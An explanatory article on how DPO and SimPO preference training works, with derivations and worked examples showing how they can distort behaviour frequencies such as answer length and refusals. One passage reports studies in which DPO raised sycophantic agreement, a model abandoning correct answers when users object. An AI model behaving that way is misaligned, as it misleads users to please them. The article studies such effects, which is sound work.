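# Direct Preference Optimisation and SimPO: how they work and why they can destabilise how often a model shows a behaviour

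## Preference pairs, log-probabilities and behaviour frequency

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and SimPO are methods for adjusting a language model after its main training. Both use a stored file that contains, for each prompt, two responses with the better one marked. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and SimPO simplified the method further in 2024. The pairs do not record how often the model should answer in the preferred way, and the rate after training can be far from what the developer expected.

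Some current training pipelines include a preference stage and others leave it out. Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is trained first to imitate example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, runs the same sequence of stages on Olmo 3 models. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a loop of many rounds. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes, however, that most recent open work on reasoning models skipped preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception.

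### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

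$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Products of several hundred such numbers become too small to handle, so practitioners add the natural logarithms instead, which here gives −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 nats. A response whose log-probability falls by one nat becomes less probable by a factor of about 2.72.

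No token can add to this sum, since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Long responses therefore have low log-probabilities whatever their quality. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 comes to about −45 nats, which is a probability of roughly 4 in 10²⁰; a 100-token answer of the same kind comes to −22. (DPO works with the sum over tokens and SimPO with the average per token.)

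The usual first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens in those responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the update with a constant weight of 1 on every token. SFT therefore gives a response's mistakes and mannerisms the same weight as the rest of it, and the training data includes no examples of what to avoid.

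### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair supplies the missing contrast by giving a prompt both a chosen response and a rejected response. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this contrast in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using responses from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT on the better of these responses lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

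The label can come from a person, another model or a rule. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the model produces two answers after SFT and people say which they prefer. Tülu 3, an open recipe, used GPT-4o to score responses from several strong models, then took the highest-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. Geng and colleagues estimated that this judging cost about $10,000, and replaced it with the rule that the larger of two models from the same family always supplies the chosen response. They trained an 8B model with a 3B model's answers as chosen and a 1.5B model's answers as rejected, and it matched Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks.

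Olmo 3's preference data mixes the last two kinds. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), it contains 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from responses by a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

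Preference labels are noisy when they always favour the larger model's response. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks such labels against known correct answers and finds that only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs contain one right and one wrong response. In most of the other pairs, both responses are wrong. When only one response is right, it comes from the larger model in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on search tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the rule is also less reliable when a dataset mixes model families, because size then no longer predicts quality.

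*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the capability gap between the two models that generate the responses from the quality gap within a particular pair. The quality gap can differ enormously between pairs from the same two models. The preference label covers the whole response and does not identify the property that earned it. If the model whose responses are preferred also writes longer answers, uses more headings or gives in more easily when a user objects, the chosen responses will tend to show those habits too.

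### From labels to rewards

To turn labels into something a training procedure can use, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is. If response 1 has reward r₁ and response 2 has reward r₂, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

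When two responses have equal rewards, each wins 50% of comparisons. When one reward is higher by ln 3, about 1.1, the response with the higher reward wins 3/(3+1), or 75%, of comparisons. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot determine the rewards' absolute level.

The data are also coarser than the formula. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets contain only one rater's verdict or the majority's choice. A response that 75% of people would prefer can therefore be recorded in the same way as one that 99% would prefer.

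### The older route, and what DPO and SimPO remove

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes these ingredients in stages. After SFT, developers train a separate reward model on the pairs, so that under the Bradley-Terry formula it gives the chosen responses higher scores. Then the policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards high scores. The objective is

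$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy from before preference training. To compute it, one samples responses from the policy, subtracts each one's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy, and averages the differences. With β = 0.1, an average difference of 10 nats reduces the reward by one unit. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that drifts away from that text can get high scores for poor answers. The penalty also preserves variety by keeping the policy from settling on a few high-reward responses.

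This arrangement takes a lot of memory and compute. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward), plus new sampling at every gradient step. DPO merges reward modelling and reinforcement learning into one loss on the stored pairs, which removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling but keeps the reference model. SimPO also removes the reference model, so its loss has no term that measures distance from the starting model.

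Training without sampling is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of stored responses. Data are on-policy when they come from the model under training or from a recent copy of it. Offline data can be on-policy at first if a developer samples pairs from the SFT model and stores them, but they stop being on-policy as training moves the policy away from the SFT model. Many datasets were never on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, and half of Olmo 3's pairs come from two Qwen models.

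Offline training with DPO or SimPO computes log-probabilities for existing text and never generates a response, so none of the quantities it computes measures how often the model shows a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that becomes common appears in the sampled responses and gets a score. To detect the same change under DPO or SimPO, someone has to pause training, sample responses from the model and count how many show the behaviour.

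### What a behaviour frequency measures

Behaviour frequency is the share of sampled responses that show a given behaviour, for a fixed set of prompts and fixed sampling settings. For a single prompt, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, write the underlying probability as a sum over the set S of all responses that show the behaviour:

$$p(S) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the same quantity "elicitation probability". The frequency over many prompts is an average, which can hide a few prompts on which the behaviour is nearly certain.

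A reported frequency means little without the prompts, the sampling settings, the detector that decides whether a response counts, and the number of samples. Xun and colleagues took 20 prompts from real user conversations and sampled a small Qwen model at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability the model assigns it. They detected behaviours by matching text patterns, such as a profane word, and drew 50 million responses per prompt. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would appear about 500 times in such a sample, which gives a relative standard error below 5%. A sample of 1,000 responses would most likely contain no examples of it.

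Sampling settings affect what a behaviour rate measures. At temperature 0 the model always takes its most probable token, so each prompt yields one response, and the rate is the share of prompts that produce the behaviour rather than the share of sampled responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a study of overlong and repetitive output, evaluates open-weight models at temperature 0 and frontier models at their providers' default settings, so the rates for the two groups are not quite comparable.

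The choice of prompts can matter even more. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They took 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly and followed each with 11 objections such as "Are you sure?". They sampled at temperature 0 and counted switches to a wrong answer. Olmo 3's 7B model switched in 12.5% of cases after SFT and 31.6% after DPO, with 95% intervals of less than a percentage point either way. They then tried six objections that name a specific wrong answer. On those, the SFT model switched 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, so a test using only these six would have suggested that DPO changed almost nothing.

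The detector also needed a rule for answers it could not read. Across all 17 objections, it found no answer letter in 1.8% of the SFT model's second answers and 6% of the DPO model's.

The probability of one particular response differs from the frequency of the behaviour it shows. A model may refuse in a third of its outputs even though any single 200-token refusal has a probability near 10⁻²⁰, because there are so many ways to phrase a refusal. Training can make a refusal in the preference data less probable without changing the overall refusal rate, if other wordings become more probable to compensate. It can also make that refusal more probable while the overall rate falls.

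Ranking accuracy also doesn't determine how often a model shows a behaviour. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of pairs in which the model assigns the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They found accuracies below 60% on common datasets for models from 2023 and 2024 trained with DPO or RLHF. On one validation set, four such models reached only 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% with log-probabilities divided by response length. Even a perfect score would not determine the frequency. For example, a model that assigns log-probabilities of −40 nats to the chosen response and −50 nats to the rejected one ranks the pair correctly, but would almost certainly produce neither in a billion samples.

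Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's newly generated output to another model's. The two measures rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the policy had moved far from the reference model.

### Four ways for a frequency to go wrong

"Destabilise" covers four outcomes here, which need different explanations. The first is overshoot, where the behaviour moves in the intended direction but goes much too far. Geng and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on pairs whose chosen responses had three bold sections and whose rejected responses had two, and the average number of bold sections per response rose from 5.9 to 81.1. This is a count rather than a share of responses, but the pattern is the same. The second is movement in the wrong direction. For example, refusals can become rarer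 after training on pairs in which the chosen response is a refusal.

A behaviour that nobody labelled may also change. For example, sycophantic agreement rose in Olmo 3, although Blank and colleagues searched the preference data and found no pair in which the assistant abandons a correct answer under pressure. The output may also collapse into repetition or text that never stops. A detector for refusals or flattery still returns a score for such output, but the score is meaningless because there is no usable answer to assess.

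## How DPO turns preference pairs into a training loss

RLHF's search for a high-scoring policy is in principle unnecessary, because its objective has a closed-form solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### From the RLHF objective to the loss

The reward and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit inside one average:

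$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms then merge into a single ratio:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right]$$

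The denominator is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible responses these products do not add up to 1, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

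The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), so minimising this quantity means minimising the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself. This step assumes that the probability of every response to every prompt can be adjusted separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, and may be unable to represent π\*.

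Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reference model must give every response a probability above zero, or the ratio is undefined. Z(x) is a harder problem because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum.

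The Bradley-Terry model removes the problem, because it uses only the difference between the two rewards. Its formula can be written as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt, so the cancellation loses nothing of value. But the step assumes that one number per response explains the labels, which rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

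What remains is to put the model under training, π_θ, in the place of π\*, and to choose its parameters θ so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. Without the term in Z(x), which cancels, each response then has an implicit reward of

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

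$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. The reward formula holds for the optimal policy, but π_θ is still being trained towards it. *f-PO* (2024), which extends DPO to other divergence measures, notes that the policy is not guaranteed to be optimal in practice, especially early in training.

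### One pair worked through

For each pair the loss needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Take a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected response of 40, with β = 0.1:

| | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Difference | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 100 | −120 | −118 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected | 40 | −60 | −59 | −1 | −0.1 |

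Both responses have become less probable than they were under the reference model, and the chosen one's probability has fallen more. The margin is −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. The implicit rewards give the recorded label a probability of σ(−0.1), or 47.5%, and the loss is −log 0.475, about 0.744. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The loss on this pair has therefore risen slightly.

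The token counts play no part in this calculation. They do under SimPO, which will give the same pair a very different score.

### Reading the gradient

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\right)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

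where r̂ is the implicit reward. Stepping against the gradient cancels the leading minus sign. The term with y_w then pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response, and the term with y_l pushes down that of the rejected one. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so the chosen response can still lose probability overall, an effect that a later section takes up.

The factor in front of the two pushes is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals one minus the probability of the recorded label under the implicit rewards, so it is large for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of +2. In the worked pair it is σ(0.1), or 0.525. Multiplying by β gives a coefficient of +0.0525 on each of the 100 chosen tokens and −0.0525 on each of the 40 rejected tokens, whereas SFT would put a weight of 1 on every token it imitates.

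"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. All pairs start with a weight of 0.5, even those where the model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. The reference log-probabilities are constants, so they affect training only through this weight.

Rafailov and colleagues tested roughly this with their "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without any such weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The baseline keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response, however low it already is.

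DPO keeps pushing the margin wider, though with less force as it grows. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that a logistic loss such as DPO's drives the margin towards infinity when the model can fit all the labels. If the data recorded a 75% to 25% split between raters, the loss would be lowest at a margin of ln 3, about 1.1, but with a single verdict per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin increases.

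### What beta and the reference model do

In the ideal solution, β sets how strongly a difference in reward changes the odds between two responses. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than the other's, its odds against the other are e^(0.1/β) times what they were under the reference model. This factor is 2.72 at β = 0.1 but only 1.22 at β = 0.5.

In the training loss, the margin is β times the number of nats the chosen response has gained on the rejected one. The weight on a pair falls below 0.1 once the margin exceeds about 2.2, which takes a gain of 22 nats with β = 0.1 but only 4.4 with β = 0.5. Training therefore pushes strongly on a pair for longer when β is small. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

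*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for models built on Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to instructions. Lowering β, which weakens the constraint, generally improved performance until the constraint became too weak. Lambert notes that some reinforcement learning runs adjust the KL penalty during training, whereas in DPO the developer picks β in advance. The data and β together then determine how far the policy moves from the reference model.

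A response's implicit reward is zero when the policy and the reference model assign it the same probability, and positive when the policy assigns it a higher probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes DPO as learning how the policy should deviate from its starting point.

In the worked pair, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 59 nats lower than the rejected response, largely because the rejected response is 60 tokens shorter. DPO subtracts this gap and leaves only the one nat by which the policy has moved. To reach a margin of 1.1, at which the implicit rewards predict a 75% win for the chosen response, the policy has to move the gap by 11 nats, from −59 to −48. The rejected response would then still be more probable under the policy by a factor of about 7 × 10²⁰. The loss can therefore fall a long way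 without the chosen response ever becoming more probable than the rejected one, which helps to explain the low ranking accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured in models after preference training.

Developers normally use the SFT model as the reference. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model that matched the preference data, they made one by training on the chosen responses alone, to bring the reference closer to the model that wrote those responses. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half.

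### Where the KL constraint goes

Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model. This is true of the ideal solution. If the data compared every pair of responses often enough to reveal all the reward differences, those differences would fix the odds between any two responses. Because probabilities add up to 1, the odds would fix the whole policy, which would be π\*, with the trade-off between reward and KL already built in. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence for the global minimum of the loss.

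A real dataset typically compares two responses per prompt. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that the loss then limits how far the ratio between the chosen and rejected probabilities can move from the reference model's ratio, but does not stop either probability from drifting. The two responses in the worked pair have a combined probability of about 10⁻²⁶ under the policy, so nearly all of the policy's probability is on other responses. If the policy shifted all of that remaining probability onto a sentence that the reference model would almost never produce, the KL divergence would be enormous, but the loss on this pair would still be 0.744.

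DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it cannot measure the KL divergence as RLHF does. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only under "global coverage", which means that no policy can make any response more than some fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does. For responses hundreds of tokens long, that number is extremely large. Under a weaker condition that is sufficient for RLHF, DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from the reference. Their method, HyPO, adds to the DPO loss a KL term computed on fresh samples from the policy. On Reddit summarisation, it achieved a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO.

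If the network cannot represent π\*, the derivation does not hold, even with unlimited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the network can express, where closeness is weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The paper gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. Training starts from equal probabilities, and almost all comparisons are between A and C.

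Raters prefer A to C, so DPO raises θ, and B, the best response, becomes less probable. With β = 10, B falls from 33.3% to 30.1% and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. Every label is drawn faithfully from the true rewards, so DPO can move a response in the wrong direction even without noisy labels. RLHF cannot lower the average reward below its starting value in this way, because it optimises that average over the policy's own responses. The example is deliberately small, and the analysis covers large β, where the policy stays near its starting point.

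### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, mainly against Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which was then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

In their most controlled test, GPT-2-large had to continue the first few words of a film review with positive sentiment, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier ranked them, giving six pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with different settings, the researchers sampled from each policy every 100 steps and measured its average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. DPO therefore kept KL low in this setting, although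 its loss does not measure KL. However, the pairs came from the SFT model itself, the texts were short, and the reward was a single simple property.

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons at temperature 0, against 57% for PPO at its best temperature. PPO's win rate fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which were not in either method's training data, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

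In a human study on Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, which supported the ranking. On the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because it matched the human judgements better.

The dialogue experiment has a weaker comparison with PPO. It used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A publicly available PPO model for this dataset did no better than the untuned Pythia under any prompt or temperature the researchers tried. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 responses from a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or exceeded this computationally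 demanding procedure, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses.

### The question the experiments left open

DPO's win rate on dialogue dipped slightly late in training. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimisation, a known problem in RLHF in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses get worse. It was unclear whether this could happen with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

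A year later, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn returned to the question with other co-authors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. They measured quality by GPT-4 win rate and tracked KL by sampling. With all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as it moved further. When β was small, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training raised the KL and lowered the win rate.

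Lower values of β led to a higher KL at the end of training, so β controls drift in practice even though the loss does not measure it. But this control is loose. At the same β, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost at once, so a β that worked for one model is a poor guide to how far another will drift. Models trained with IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin, generally stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO.

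Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a DPO model's win rate and how accurately its implicit rewards ranked the preference pairs, and the training loss predicted win rate no better. A developer who watched only these two statistics would have had little warning of the decline and could not have told which checkpoint wrote the best summaries.

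## How SimPO drops the reference model and averages over length

DPO rewards a response for gaining probability relative to the reference model, but the trained policy generates text without the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued in *SimPO* that this mismatch may limit DPO's performance, and proposed a reward that uses only the policy's probabilities.

Under DPO, the chosen response can have the higher implicit reward while the policy still assigns the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of a 100-token chosen response from −160 to −150 nats and lowered that of a 40-token rejected response from −48 to −50. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and −0.2, so the margin is 1.2. But the chosen response averages −1.5 nats per token and the rejected one −1.25. Meng and colleagues trained a model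 with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found that the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs where the chosen response had the higher DPO reward.

How much this mismatch matters depends on how the model generates text. Beam search keeps several partial responses and commonly ranks them by average log-probability. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time and never compares whole responses. Meng and colleagues say that average log-probability only approximates the quantity that guides generation. They used sampling on one of their main benchmarks and greedy decoding (temperature 0) on another. The mismatch therefore explains SimPO's origin better than its effectiveness.

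### The reward, the target margin and the loss

If DPO's reference model were removed with no other change, the reward would be β times the response's summed log-probability, which penalises length heavily. In the DPO example, the 100-token chosen response would have a summed log-probability 60 nats lower than the 40-token rejected one. To close such gaps, training would have to make the tokens of long chosen responses extremely probable, which Meng and colleagues warn can lead to degenerate text.

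SimPO instead divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

It also subtracts a positive constant, the target margin γ, from the difference between the two rewards. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

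The loss on a pair falls below log 2 only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by more than γ/β nats. With γ = 0, any lead would be enough. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the required lead is 0.5 nats, so a typical token of the chosen response has to be 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

Meng and colleagues rearrange DPO's loss to show that it also contains a margin like γ, which the reference model sets separately for each pair. This margin equals β log π_ref(y_w | x) − β log π_ref(y_l | x). In the worked pair it is 0.1 × (−118 + 59) = −5.9, so the policy's scaled gap, now −6.0, only has to rise above −5.9. The margin is low when the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, however far the model has to move to reach it.

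β also changes role in SimPO, where it only scales the reward because there is no reference model to tie the solution to. SimPO needs larger values of β than DPO because average log-probabilities per token differ by tenths of a nat, while summed log-probabilities can differ by tens of nats. Meng and colleagues used 2.0 or 2.5 in their main SimPO runs and searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

### The worked pair under SimPO

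In the worked pair, the chosen response averages −120/100 = −1.2 nats per token and the rejected one −60/40 = −1.5. With β = 2 the rewards are −2.4 and −3.0, so the margin is 0.6. Subtracting γ = 1 leaves −0.4, and the loss is −log σ(−0.4), about 0.913. SimPO ranks the pair correctly, unlike DPO, but the chosen response leads by only 0.3 nats per token, short of the 0.5 target.

The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

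where the weight s_θ is σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w) + γ), here σ(0.4), or 0.599. Multiplying by β and dividing by each length gives the push on a single token:

| | DPO (β = 0.1) | SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| Push on each of the 100 chosen tokens | +0.0525 | +0.0120 |
| Push on each of the 40 rejected tokens | −0.0525 | −0.0299 |
| Total push on the chosen response | +5.25 | +1.20 |
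| Total push on the rejected response | −2.10 | −1.20 |

DPO pushes every token equally hard, so the longer response receives a larger total push. SimPO gives both responses the same total, so it pushes each token of the rejected response 2.5 times as hard as each token of the chosen one. This factor is always the ratio of the lengths. If the rejected response is a 20-token refusal and the chosen response is a 400-token answer, SimPO pushes each token of the refusal 20 times as hard as each token of the answer.

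At the first training step, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. SimPO instead gives more weight to pairs in which the rejected response has the higher average log-probability, and less to pairs that the model already orders well.

### What holds the model near its starting point

SimPO's loss does not keep the policy near the starting model. Meng and colleagues say the policy stays close because of a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many kinds of task, and the general robustness of large language models. They report a reasonably small KL divergence from the reference model, but they measured it only on held-out chosen responses, so it cannot show drift towards text outside the dataset. They acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, though they saw no collapse in properly tuned runs.

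Dropping the reference model also saves time and memory. On eight H100 processors, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per processor than a standard DPO implementation. DPO can match the memory saving by using stored reference log-probabilities.

### How DPO came to lengthen answers

Giving long answers is a behaviour whose frequency can be measured, for example as the share of answers longer than 200 tokens, but most papers report only the average length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the two human-preference datasets from the original DPO experiments. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's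 answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything it had trained on. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

Most of the change came early. In the dialogue run, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak reflects GPT-4's known preference for long answers. If so, the model quickly learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rewarded, and then failed to learn subtler properties.

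To find the cause, they computed DPO's implicit reward on responses from the dataset and on responses generated by the trained policy. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's. They conclude that a weak preference in the data becomes a strong one when the implicit reward is applied to text unlike the training data. But part of the correlation may be arithmetic. On text the policy generates, its log-probability for each token is on average higher than the reference model's, so the sum of the differences tends to grow with length even if nothing has gone wrong.

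Summing over tokens may also contribute to the lengthening. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute part of DPO's verbosity to the algorithm and not only to biased labels. *SteadyThought* (2026) similarly describes DPO as adding up a contribution from every token, which makes the strength of the preference signal depend on length. The table above shows the effect in one pair, where the longer response receives two and a half times the total push.

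Park and colleagues addressed the problem with a method known as R-DPO, which adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin inside DPO's loss. With α = 0.01, this raises the worked pair's margin from −0.1 to 0.5 and lowers its weight in the gradient from 0.525 to 0.378. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer response won and more from pairs in which the shorter one won. On the dialogue data, the R-DPO model ended with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at nearly half the answer length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. These experiments used one model size and two small datasets.

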